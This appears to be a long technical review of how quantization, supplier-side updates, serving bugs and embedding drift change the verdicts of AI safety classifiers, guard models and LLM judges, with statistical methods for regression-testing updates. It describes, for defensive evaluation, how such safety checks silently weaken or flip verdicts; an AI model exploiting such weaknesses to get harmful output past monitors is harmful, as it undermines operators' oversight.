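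Measurements of a model's internal activity have so far not worked well as a shortcut, although they do not require anyone to judge replies. Earlier research had identified a direction in a model's activations associated with refusing. Kaya found that the 4-bit copies moved along it as expected, but so did several copies whose behaviour had not changed. The four internal measures Kadadekar tried could not pick out the dangerous builds.

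A single internal measure may not be enough, because a model can recognise a dangerous request and still comply with it. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Silent Alarm*, which measures whether a model registers danger before it writes its first token.

A simpler screen did better in Kadadekar's study. It measured how much the opening words and length of a model's refusals had changed. It flagged all nine of these builds, plus a borderline tenth, and classed 23 of the 45 as low-risk. But Kadadekar tuned the screen on the same 45 builds and says it needs recalibrating before it is used elsewhere.

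### Why the audits disagree

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reported more reassuring results. Prasad and Pal tested nine chat models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at different sampling temperatures, and used a panel of six judge models to label about 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often at 4 bits than at 16. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. They consider standard quantization reasonable for models with strong safety training, and found that random sampling caused more unstable verdicts than quantization did.

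Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Kaya's three models responded differently to the same 4-bit method. Kadadekar's largest drops in refusals were in two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-2, while Mistral 7B lost only 12 to 16 points with the same two methods. An average over one set of models is therefore a poor guide to another set.

The quantization method also matters, but knowing which method was used is not enough to predict its effect on safety. Prasad and Pal's 4-bit copies used AWQ, one of the two methods that did badly in Kadadekar's study. Kharinaev and colleagues, in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), assessed 66 quantized variants of four models and found no method that was consistently the safest. *Q-resafe* (2025) shows that settings outside the quantized file can also matter. Lowering the sampling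 temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 made Llama 2 7B comply with one harmful request it had refused.

An audit's conclusion also depends on what it measures. An audit based only on attack success would count Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B among the models that quantization did not harm, even though it refused more harmless requests. Measuring the fall in refusals can overstate the harm, because a reply that neither refuses nor helps also counts as a lost refusal.

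*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) estimated the size of this effect in eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. After 4-bit quantization, a program that searches for typical refusal phrases recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals. After using human labels to correct the figures, the paper estimated that 2.6 points of the fall came from harmful replies, about 1.0 from harmless replies that did not refuse, and 1.1 from refusals that the program no longer recognised.

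That was after the researchers had repaired the program. The original version missed some refusals from one family of models because it looked for phrases with a straight apostrophe, as in "can't", and those models wrote a curly one. It also checked only the first 200 characters, so it missed refusals that came after a long preamble. On a sample of replies that included many of these difficult cases, the original version found a third of the refusals that human readers found.

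Abbas and colleagues give a formula that shows when such errors matter:

measured rate = s × r + (1 - c) × (1 - r)

Here r is the true rate of harmful replies, s is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and c is the share of harmless replies that it correctly passes. Suppose a judge never raises a false alarm (c = 1) and catches 80% of harmful replies (s = 0.8). If quantization raises the true rate from 20% to 30%, the measured rate rises from 16% to 24%, which is the right direction but a smaller change than the true one.

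Suppose the true rate stays at 20%, but quantization changes the style of the harmful replies so that the judge catches only 60% of them. The measured rate falls from 16% to 12%, and the model looks safer than before when it is not. Someone comparing a model with its quantized copy therefore needs to know whether the judge makes the same errors on both. Abbas and colleagues had too few human labels to settle this. They found no significant difference in the judge's errors, but could not rule out one large enough to cancel or double the estimated rise in harmful replies.

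Even 8-bit quantization can cause a net shift if the software rounds more than the weights. Abbas and colleagues used LLM.int8(), a format that also rounds the network's intermediate results to 8 bits, and one of their eight models refused about 10 percentage points more often. This rounding also made the models more sensitive to batching. Rearranging a batch changed up to 6.4% of the answers to a multiple-choice test, compared with at most 0.6% at 16 bits. Kaya's 8-bit copies were stable, but only their weights were rounded, so other models described as 8-bit may be less stable.

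No audit used its own prompts and judge to retest the builds another audit had tested. Differences in models, methods and scoring could plausibly explain the conflicting results, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

### What quantization does to a margin

For safety classifiers, most of which make one decision per message, the better guide is the effect of quantization on a single margin. According to Kaya, a study of sixteen models by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) found that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise to them, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives their rule as

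m′ ≈ c × m + b

where m is the margin before quantization, m′ the margin after it, and c is usually below 1. If b is zero, shrinking alone cannot flip a choice between two options, because a positive margin stays positive. Like a repetition penalty, though, it can still move a guard model's score across a higher threshold, such as 0.9.

*Sirius-Tiamat* tested the rule on a small model that makes each decision in one pass, and found a different pattern. At 4 bits its margins moved down by 0.43 on average, with considerable random variation, but did not shrink (c was 1.01). Adjusting the threshold can partly correct such a shift. About 0.5% of decisions flipped at 8 bits, 4% to 5% at 4 bits, and around 14% to 15% at 3 bits. These figures came from the model's own type of task, where only 4% of items had a margin below 1. On public test sets, 59% of items did, and the same quantization flipped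 more decisions.

For reward models, random noise was a good description. Shewale and colleagues estimated the chance of a flip as

P(flip) = Φ(-|m|/σ)

where σ is the typical size of the quantization error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision whose margin equals the typical error has a 16% chance of flipping, and one with twice that margin has a 2% chance. In all 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the flips had margins below twice the typical error.

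In all three descriptions, most flips occur near the threshold, and the same is true in Blagojevich and Sunderland's results for decision models. For the smaller of their two models, the original version was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of the questions, and these accounted for 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the build. Rechecking borderline cases would therefore catch most changes but not all, since one 4-bit build changed 11 of the 18,125 decisions in which the original was at least 90% confident.

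### Guard models and judges

There is very little direct evidence on how quantization affects guard models. The question matters in practice because Meta publishes a 4-bit guard model, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4. The audits by Kaya, Kadadekar, Prasad and Pal, and Abbas and colleagues all measured the replies of chat models, and none compared a guard model's classifications before and after quantization.

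A yes-or-no reading test in Abbas and colleagues' study is closer to a guard model's task. After 4-bit quantization, Llama 3.2 1B answered "yes" to 38% of the questions, down from 48%, and its stated confidence became less reliable. Adding one constant to its raw scores reversed the loss of reliability. If a guard model that answers "yes" for harmful content shifted in the same way, it would let more harmful content through, and a new threshold might correct much of the problem. But the test measured reading comprehension, so it can't be used to estimate how often guard models shift like this.

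Shewale and colleagues quantized three chat models that judged which of two replies was better in quality, not safety. Rounding to 4 bits changed 6.4% of the decisions of the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy hardly changed, because 96 decisions became right and 94 became wrong. The share of changed decisions was 8.0% for Mistral-7B and 37.6% for Qwen2.5-3B. Judges with more near-ties had more changed decisions. For Qwen2.5-3B, 90% of the comparisons had margins below twice the typical quantization error.

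A laboratory that uses its judge's labels to choose which failures to investigate could investigate different ones after switching to a 4-bit copy of the judge, even if the average score stayed the same.

Kaya's main judge was itself a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-14B, and it missed many harmful replies. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which build had written them. By these labels, 38.3% of Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start replies were harmful, but the judge had found only 21.1%. The human labels and the judge both showed a 4-bit shift in the same direction, but the labels put it at 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4, instead of 6.2.

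The judge may have missed these replies because of how it handled unfinished text, rather than because it was quantized. Kaya cut replies off after 128 tokens, and many stopped just as the model was beginning to comply. Kaya counted these as harmful, while the judge tended to flag a reply only if harmful content had already appeared. The two disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that were cut short and on 12.9% of the others. Kaya did not run the judge at full precision on the same replies, so the study does not show how much of the disagreement came from the judge's 4-bit weights and how much from its stricter standard for unfinished text.

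## Changes in hosted services and upstream models

A classifier's verdicts can also change when a supplier changes something on its own servers, even if the operator has installed nothing and changed no settings. This can affect operators who send messages to a hosted moderation service, use a chat model through an API as a judge, or run a small classifier on the activations of someone else's model.

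*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the supplier keeps the model but serves it differently, for example on new infrastructure or with other default settings. In product drift, the supplier puts a different model behind the same name, or withdraws the model. A customer who sees only the outputs usually can't tell which has happened.

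### Perspective's changing toxicity scores

The best-documented case is Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores short texts between 0 and 1 for toxicity and related attributes, such as insult and threat. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. They found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data.

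Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, tested whether Perspective's scores had stayed the same. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web that other researchers had scored with Perspective by September 2020. With a threshold of 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so roughly 10% of the labels changed. Nearly all of these changes went in one direction, whereas flips caused by rounding often cancel out.

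The harm came from comparing old scores with new ones, many of which look like corrections. The score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for some texts with unusual compound swear words rose from about 0.1 to almost 0.9.

HELM, a benchmark that adds new language models over time, unintentionally compared scores from different versions of Perspective, because it scored each model's replies with the version running when the model joined. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved replies of all 37 models. The share of toxic replies changed for 13 models, in some cases only slightly, but 24 models changed rank. In the ranking from least to most toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, although its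 share of toxic replies fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Scores for recently added models did not change, so the old ranking had put some earlier models at a disadvantage.

Perspective's users could not ask for an earlier version. Jigsaw announced some changes in an online group but warned that it could not announce every model update. Hartmann and colleagues also note that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation.

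Nobody will be able to repeat such a comparison once Perspective shuts down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare a new classifier with those scores, but they will not be able to use Perspective to score a new model's replies.

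### Version names and notices

OpenAI's *Moderations*, a reference page for developers, lists both a dated moderation model, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and names that end in "latest". A customer who uses a "latest" name gets a new model whenever OpenAI reassigns that name. The dated name should prevent that, but OpenAI's warning for the whole service that thresholds may need recalibration does not exempt it.

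An announced upgrade can change what a score means. When OpenAI introduced its current family of moderation models in 2024, it calibrated the scores to reflect the likelihood that content matches a category (OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*). Suppose an older model scored a group of messages at 0.4, and 70% of them were violations. A calibrated model would score them at about 0.7. An operator who blocks messages scoring 0.5 or higher would have allowed these messages before the upgrade and would block them after it, even if both models rank all messages in the same order.

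Operators who rely on OpenAI's ready-made flags do not have to choose thresholds, but a participant in the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* pointed out that OpenAI does not publish the ones it uses and that they are not simply 0.5.

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service passes prompts and replies through a content filter that grades their severity. Bedhiafi (2025) wrote in *updates to content filtering*, on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, that the filter has no public changelog and that Microsoft does not always announce updates individually. Bedhiafi is a volunteer moderator, so this is not an official statement.

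In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (January 2026), a developer at LG Electronics reported that Microsoft's content filter had changed its verdict on two Korean requests, one for the latest IT news and one for news about Yemen. The filter used to block both as high-severity violence but now let them through as low severity, although the developer had not changed its configuration. The new verdict on the IT news request looks right, since the request is not violent, but the developer could not tell whether the filter had become more accurate or merely more lenient. In its published reply, Microsoft recommended filter settings and recorded the case as resolved, but did not say whether the underlying model had changed.

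Microsoft offers some control over versions through the dated interface versions of Azure AI Content Safety, a separate moderation service. In October 2024, Microsoft announced that it would retire all but three of these versions (Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*). An interface version normally fixes the format of requests and replies, but the model behind it may still change.

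Microsoft introduced a new default policy for the Azure OpenAI filter in 2024 but left existing deployments unchanged, according to *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*. This protects existing customers from a sudden change, but two deployments of the same chat model can have different filters because they were created at different times, and an operator who rebuilds a deployment may get a different filter.

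Google's services differ in whether users can choose a model version. Google Cloud's *Version history* records that a client for its text moderation service gained a model version field in its requests in July 2024, whereas Perspective never offered such a choice.

### Chat models and judges behind a fixed name

A hosted model's behaviour can change while its dated name stays the same. Facchini sent identical prompt files to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and September 2026, making 5,400 calls each time. The model played an investor deciding how much money to give a startup, and the founder's name and university varied. The pattern across nine measured biases changed between the two runs (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage for French names disappeared.

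A repeat five weeks after the second round showed no detectable change, which makes ordinary run-to-run variation a less likely explanation. However, no single bias had changed significantly under the strictest test, and the 2025 calls did not record which model the server reported. The task was also very different from safety classification, so the result is a reason to retest a hosted judge but can't be used to estimate how much its labels will change.

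Suppliers also replace models openly. Facchini found that they promised between zero and six months' notice, in documents they can edit at any time. In both cases that could be checked, they did not meet the stated notice period. From 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to its successor, gemini-3.8-flash. Google documented the change, but programs that used the old name kept running and received answers from the new model.

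A new version of a model can judge noticeably differently from the one it replaces. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that mark essays. All five changed how severely the model marked, and four also changed a standard measure of agreement between raters. Even within one family of models, some updates made marking stricter and others made it more lenient, so a laboratory can't correct for an upgrade by assuming that newer judges are always stricter. Safety judges might shift more or less than essay markers.

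### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in its servers and software, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes:

| Fault | Main models affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|
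| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Peak on 31 August |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler fault affected the selection of likely tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

The routing fault involved the context window, the amount of text a model can take in. In its worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log written before the company's full account, dates what appears to be the same fault from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater effect from 29 August.

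TPUs are Google's AI chips, and a compiler translates a model's code into instructions for them. Before choosing the next token, a server often narrows the choice to the k most probable candidates. An approximate search for these candidates is faster than an exact one, but a hidden compiler bug caused errors in the approximate search. The server could therefore pick a poor token even when the network had calculated reasonable probabilities.

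Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline. *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", so a wrong token mid-answer might not spoil the result. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Claude runs on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic said detailed user reports helped it find the faults.

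Mike Hearn, a developer quoted by InfoQ, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one component at a time. Such a test could compare the fast search with an exact one on known probabilities, and so catch errors even when a wrong token did not ruin an answer.

These incidents concerned the quality of Claude's answers, and the published accounts do not report any effect on a safety classifier. The same compiler fault could affect a guard model more, because a one-word verdict leaves no later words in which to correct a mistake. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.95 and "safe" 0.05. If the search for the most probable token misses "unsafe", the model writes "safe". An operator who reads the probabilities before the faulty step would still see 0.95 for "unsafe".

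In April 2026 Anthropic reported another series of problems, this time in Claude Code, its programming tool, and two related products (Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). The models and the servers that run them were unaffected. The causes were three changes in the software around them:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
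- On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made this happen at every later turn instead of once, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic's tests again failed to reproduce the problems at first. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the instruction to be brief, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. The bug in clearing old reasoning had passed code reviews and automated tests, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle.

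Someone who called the models directly through Anthropic's interface would have avoided all three changes. A laboratory that runs its judge inside a finished product also depends on that product's hidden instructions and default effort setting, which can change while the model's name stays the same.

### Classifiers that read another model's embeddings

Some safety classifiers are just a small scoring layer on top of another model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts. Activation probes work in much the same way. The scoring layer computes

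z = w·e + b

where e is the embedding, w a list of learned weights and b a constant. Each weight applies to one position in the embedding, so the classifier works only as long as each position keeps its meaning.

Retraining the upstream model that produces the embeddings can change what each number in an embedding means. Suppose embeddings have just two numbers, and a threat gives (0.8, 0.6) while a greeting gives (0.6, 0.8). The classifier subtracts the second number from the first and multiplies by 10, so the threat scores 2 and the greeting scores -2. A retrained upstream model might hold the same information with the two numbers swapped. The threat then scores -2 and the greeting scores 2, so the classifier gets both wrong with the same 88% confidence as before. The upstream model has not become worse, and the developer could repair the classifier by retraining it on the new embeddings.

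*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a workshop paper by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), simulated changes of this kind. The researchers used two Qwen language models to compute embeddings of 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic. They trained a scoring layer on 7,000 of the comments, then kept it fixed and perturbed the embeddings of 2,000 others. Perturbations with a strength below 0.01 lowered the ROC-AUC by less than 5%. At 0.02, it fell from 85% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

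The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. An operator who watched only average confidence could easily miss the failure, but testing the classifier on labelled messages would reveal it at once.

Sahoo and colleagues equate a disturbance of strength 0.02 with turning the embedding by about 1°, but their formula for random noise turns it by about 31°. The formula adds a separate random number, typically about 0.02 in size, to each of the embedding's 896 positions. The noise as a whole therefore has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, compared with a length of 1 for the embedding.

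The paper also tests moving every embedding by the same small step in one direction, and the figure of 1° is about right for this case. Such a step adds almost the same amount to every score, so it should leave the ROC-AUC nearly unchanged. The paper reports a collapse here too, which its formulas do not explain.

Probably none of these disturbances closely resembles a real update. Random noise differs from text to text and destroys information, whereas an updated model applies the same new calculations to every text and may preserve the information in another form. A new kernel might barely move the embeddings, while a newly trained model could rearrange them completely. Sahoo and colleagues argue that their test probably understates the danger, but they acknowledge in an appendix that real updates may behave differently, and they list the size of real drift as an unknown. A more direct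 test would run an old classifier on embeddings of the same labelled texts from two successive releases of a model.

They advise treating such a classifier as specific to one version of the upstream model and retraining it whenever that model changes. This advice does not depend on the exact figures. An operator who holds the upstream weights can decide when the model changes, but one who buys embeddings from a hosted service needs the supplier to announce the change. If the new embeddings have a different length, the classifier will at least stop with an error.

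### What an operator can see from outside

The model name that a service returns with its answer is the easiest signal to check. It can reveal that the service openly redirected a request to another model, but it doesn't reveal every change. In Facchini's second round, the returned name matched the requested one in every call, but the pattern of biases differed from the year before. Some interfaces have returned a system fingerprint, a short code meant to change when the supplier alters the serving set-up. Operators can use a new fingerprint as a cue to retest, but it doesn't show what changed or whether any verdict flipped.

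Repeated probes send the same inputs at regular intervals and measure the outputs directly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a public system that does this, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They used the same text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues throughout. Every two weeks they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model to repeat each page, and every week they sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation service.

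In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more pages related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing pages about abortion medication. OpenAI had not announced either change. But its moderation service stayed constant between public updates, and an older moderation model's results matched records from July 2024. A hosted classifier can therefore remain stable for long periods, and changes in the chat models' refusals don't indicate how often it changes.

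The reasons for the shifts are unknown. Dai and colleagues point to political events at the time but have no evidence that these events caused the shifts. Refusals can also have little to do with the topic. In the first round, page length was a stated reason for 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals. The system recognises refusals from a list of phrases that the researchers compiled from each model's first round of replies, so it could miss later refusals that are worded differently.

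Probes can also miss faults that affect only some requests. Anthropic's routing error affected 16% of requests at its peak. If a fault affects that share of requests at random, there is a 3% chance that 20 probes will all miss it. If it affects 1%, the chance is 82%. Even a probe that reaches a faulty server may receive the usual verdict. Telling a real change from ordinary variation between batches requires repeated runs and a statistical test.

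Saved scores can narrow down the cause. If a moderation service returns the same scores as before but different flags, the supplier has probably moved a threshold. If the scores have changed too, the cause could be a new model, a different number format or a fault on one group of servers. An outsider usually has to ask the supplier which it was.

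## Testing for changes after an update

An operator who runs a classifier on its own servers can test an update before it reaches users. The usual method is a regression test, which compares the old and new versions' outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Some comparisons take seconds on an ordinary computer, while others need people to read thousands of messages, so it makes sense to start with the quickest.

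### Four comparisons, cheapest first

The comparison that takes the least compute uses only token IDs and needs no GPU. For each test input, the operator saves the exact sequence that the network receives, including the template, special tokens and any padding, and checks that the new version produces the same one. This catches faults in normalizers, templates and length limits, such as the missing character map in version 5 of Transformers, but not changes that occur after tokenization.

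The operator should record the numbers inside the serving engine. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2, an open chat model from Moonshot AI. Most replies were broken when vLLM built the prompt, but not when the engineer called the tokenizer directly and sent vLLM the finished text. For security, vLLM passed on only the settings that the tokenizer's template function listed by name. Kimi's function did not list the setting that marks the start of the model's turn, so vLLM dropped it without an error, and a test of the tokenizer alone would have missed the problem.

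If the tokens match, the operator can compare scores. The comparison usually needs a tolerance, because a new kernel can change the last digits. The tolerance should apply to the raw score z, since a large change in z can barely change a probability near 0 or 1. When Cooper and colleagues' chat models ran in bfloat16, changing only the GPU typically moved the gap between the top two tokens by about 0.06. A tolerance of 0.0001 would therefore raise constant alarms, while a tolerance of 0.5 would miss shifts large enough to flip many verdicts.

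A tolerance for single inputs can also miss a small shift that affects all of them. Suppose rounding typically moves each z by 0.06 in a random direction, and an update lowers every z by a further 0.03. No single score looks wrong, but the average of 2,000 such differences has a standard error of only 0.06/√2000, or about 0.0013, so an average of -0.03 is far too large to be due to chance. The average can be calculated from the same scores as the largest difference, so the test can check both without running the classifier again.

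Comparing a classifier's scores before and after an update detects changes in number formats, attention routines and image resizing, but not changes in the threshold or in the code that reads "safe" or "unsafe" from a guard model's reply. To detect those, the operator has to run the whole system as it runs for users and compare its verdicts. Comparing verdicts does not detect score changes that do not cross the operator's threshold, and it does not show which version was right.

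Determining whether an update helped or hurt requires labelled data, which is expensive because people have to read the messages. With labels, the operator can compare how many harmful messages each version misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. These rates do not replace the comparison of individual verdicts, because they do not show changes that cancel out.

If the tokens and scores match bit for bit, and the code that turns scores into verdicts has not changed, the verdicts must match too, so there is no need to compare them.

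### Choosing the fixed inputs

Ordinary English messages with clear answers would pass almost any of the updates described so far. A useful set needs inputs that particular faults would affect:

- **Cases near the threshold.** The operator can pick these from saved scores, on both sides of the threshold. If customers apply several thresholds to the same score, each one needs its own cases.
- **Several languages and scripts.** These should include full-width letters, joined letters copied from PDF files, decorative letters and emoji, as well as ordinary text in each language that users write.
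- **Long and short inputs.** Some should fall just below the length limit and some just above it, with the harmful part at the beginning in some and at the end in others. Very short messages matter too, because padding makes up more of their input.
- **Harmless controls.** A classifier that blocks everything looks perfect on a set of threats. Controls should include messages that merely look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.
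- **A random sample of real traffic.** This is the only group that represents what users send, and it may contain problems that nobody thought of.

The operator should also run the inputs both alone and in mixed batches, since the other messages in a batch can affect a score.

Harmless controls need variety too. Kaya used 250 plainly worded safe requests and 210 written like jailbreaks, and only the second group revealed the 4-bit Llama model's extra refusals. Kadadekar's questions about knowledge and reasoning are another control. If those answers change as often as refusals do, the update has probably affected the model in general rather than its safety behaviour in particular.

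### Why borderline cases cannot give the overall flip rate

Cases near the threshold flip first, so they help detect small changes, but their flip rate is usually much higher than the rate in ordinary traffic. When Kadadekar repeated part of the batching experiment on a set of prompts enriched with sensitive cases, safety labels flipped in 1.68% of rows, compared with 0.51% in the full set.

An operator can correct for this by weighting each group by its share of traffic. Suppose 3% of real messages lie near the threshold, and 8% of the test cases from that region flip. Among randomly chosen messages from the other 97%, 0.01% flip. The overall churn is then

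0.03 × 8% + 0.97 × 0.01% ≈ 0.25%

Reporting the 8% as the churn would overstate it by a factor of 32. A set of borderline messages can also understate churn. If an update garbles full-width letters, it may flip messages with wide margins, but a set of borderline English messages would show no flips.

### Counting flips in each direction

Suppose an update flips 42 verdicts, 30 from blocked to passed and 12 from passed to blocked. If the update had no tendency in either direction, each flip would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the two counts, b and c, depart from an even split:

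(b - c)²/(b + c) = (30 - 12)²/42 = 7.7

When there is no real tendency, this number exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and 7.7 about 0.5% of the time, so the new version probably lets more messages through. Adding up the coin-toss probabilities instead gives an exact figure, which is 0.8% here. This exact method is safer when there are few flips, and Kaya used it throughout. For the earlier example of 40 flips one way and 35 the other, the formula gives 0.3, so there is no sign of a net shift.

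The calculation uses only the inputs that flipped. Thirty flips in one direction and 12 in the other are equally strong evidence of a tendency in a sample of 1,000 messages or 100,000, but the shift is 1.8 percentage points in the first case and 0.018 in the second. An operator needs to look at the size of the shift as well as the test result.

Testing many groups separately produces false alarms. If an operator tests 20 languages at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 - 0.95^20, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Kaya corrected for this with Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence for each result as the number of tests grows.

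### How many inputs a test needs

If an update flips a share f of verdicts, a random sample of n inputs contains at least one flip with probability 1 - (1 - f)^n. Kadadekar's corrected rate for batching was about 0.16%, which came from chat models' refusals and serves here only as an example of a rare change. At that rate, a sample of 500 inputs has only a 55% chance of including a flip, and a 95% chance requires about 1,870 inputs.

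The same formula gives an upper limit on the flip rate when a test finds no flips. If 3,000 random inputs show none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, because at that rate a sample of 3,000 would contain no flips 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of inputs approximates this limit. A service that handles 10 million messages a day could pass such a test and still have up to 10,000 changed verdicts a day.

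Detecting a tendency takes more inputs than detecting a single flip. For a churn of ψ and a net shift of d, the number needed for an 80% chance of a significant McNemar result is approximately

n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ - d²))²/d²

With a churn of 2% and a net shift of 1 percentage point, this gives about 1,600 inputs. If the net shift is half a point, the operator needs about 6,300.

These calculations assume independent inputs. Ten rewordings of one threat tend to flip together, so they provide less information than ten unrelated threats. Kaya accounted for this in one set of prompts by grouping the variants of each question before calculating the uncertainty.

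### Showing that two versions agree

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. If 1,000 messages produce 20 flips one way and 14 the other, McNemar's formula gives 1.1, which is not significant. But the estimated shift is 0.6 percentage points, with a 90% interval from -0.4 to 1.6, so the data are compatible with both no shift and a shift of 1.5 points.

Equivalence testing requires evidence that the versions agree. Before the test, the operator chooses the largest acceptable shift, say 1 point in either direction. The versions count as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the shift lies inside that margin. The test of 1,000 messages does not meet this condition, so it shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

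If the test covers 10,000 messages and the flip rates stay the same, 200 messages flip one way and 140 the other. The shift is still 0.6 points, but the interval narrows to between 0.3 and 0.9. McNemar's formula gives 10.6, so the shift is real. The versions are also equivalent by the operator's standard, because the shift is below the limit the operator had set.

Kaya's study shows how hard it can be to establish equivalence. The margin was 5 points, and two of the three 4-bit models met it in the forced start according to the judge's labels. With human labels, the interval for one of those models ran from -9.1 to +10.7 points. The human labels did not contradict the judge's, but humans labeled too few replies to confirm equivalence.

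Choosing the margin requires a judgment about harm that statistics cannot provide. A 1-point shift may be tolerable for mild insults but not for threats of violence. A margin on the net shift does not limit churn, so an operator who cares about individual users needs a separate limit on churn.

### A harmless change for comparison

Even an acceptable change flips some verdicts, so the operator needs to know how many flips are normal. The operator can measure this by rerunning the same inputs through the old version after a change it already considers harmless, such as a restart, a different load or another approved GPU. If a restart flips 9 of 10,000 verdicts and an update flips 14, there is little reason to suspect the update. If the update flips 60, it has had an effect that a restart does not. Kaya used the 8-bit copies this way to show how many labels change when the overall rate stays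 the same.

Deciding which changes count as harmless takes judgement, because a baseline that allows too much variation hides real faults. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) built such a baseline to check whether a supplier runs a chat model correctly. Their method runs a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed and measures how far each of the supplier's tokens departs from the copy's choice. They collected measurements from correct runs on two types of GPU, with one or four GPUs and two kinds of software, then introduced faults on purpose.

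The method easily detected large faults, separating 4-bit copies from correct runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens. But for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the three models, correct runs varied so much that the method could not distinguish two small faults from normal variation. One was a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and the other was a simulated bug that picked at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. When the trusted copy used the same type of GPU and the same software as the supplier, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest faults.

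One supposedly correct set-up, running this model with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, changed the model's outputs about as much as one of the deliberate faults, storing part of its working memory in 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of the main baseline and note that users have to decide for themselves which differences to accept. For a classifier, the safest baseline is usually a narrow one that includes only changes that already happen in everyday operation.

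### Keeping the judge fixed and reading the flips

A library update may affect both a chat model and the judge that labels its replies. The operator should therefore keep the judge in its old environment while testing the chat model, then test the judge separately on saved replies. Suppose the share of replies labelled harmful comes out as follows:

| | Old judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old replies | 12.0% | 14.5% |
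| New replies | 12.3% | 14.8% |

The table shows that 2.5 points of the 2.8-point rise, from 12.0% to 14.8%, came from the judge. An operator who updated everything at once would see only the total rise and might conclude that the chat model had become less safe.

It also helps to hide from the judge which version produced a reply. In Kadadekar's study of how the other requests in a batch affect refusals, the judge received only the prompt and the reply.

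People should then read the apparent flips. In Kadadekar's first study, only 17 of the 63 reviewed flips were real. In Kaya's results, the judge gave different labels to 101 pairs of forced-start replies from Qwen2.5-3B and its 4-bit copy, but by Kaya's own labels only 43 of those pairs contained one harmful reply and one harmless one. The 4-bit copy gave the harmful reply in 34 of the 43.

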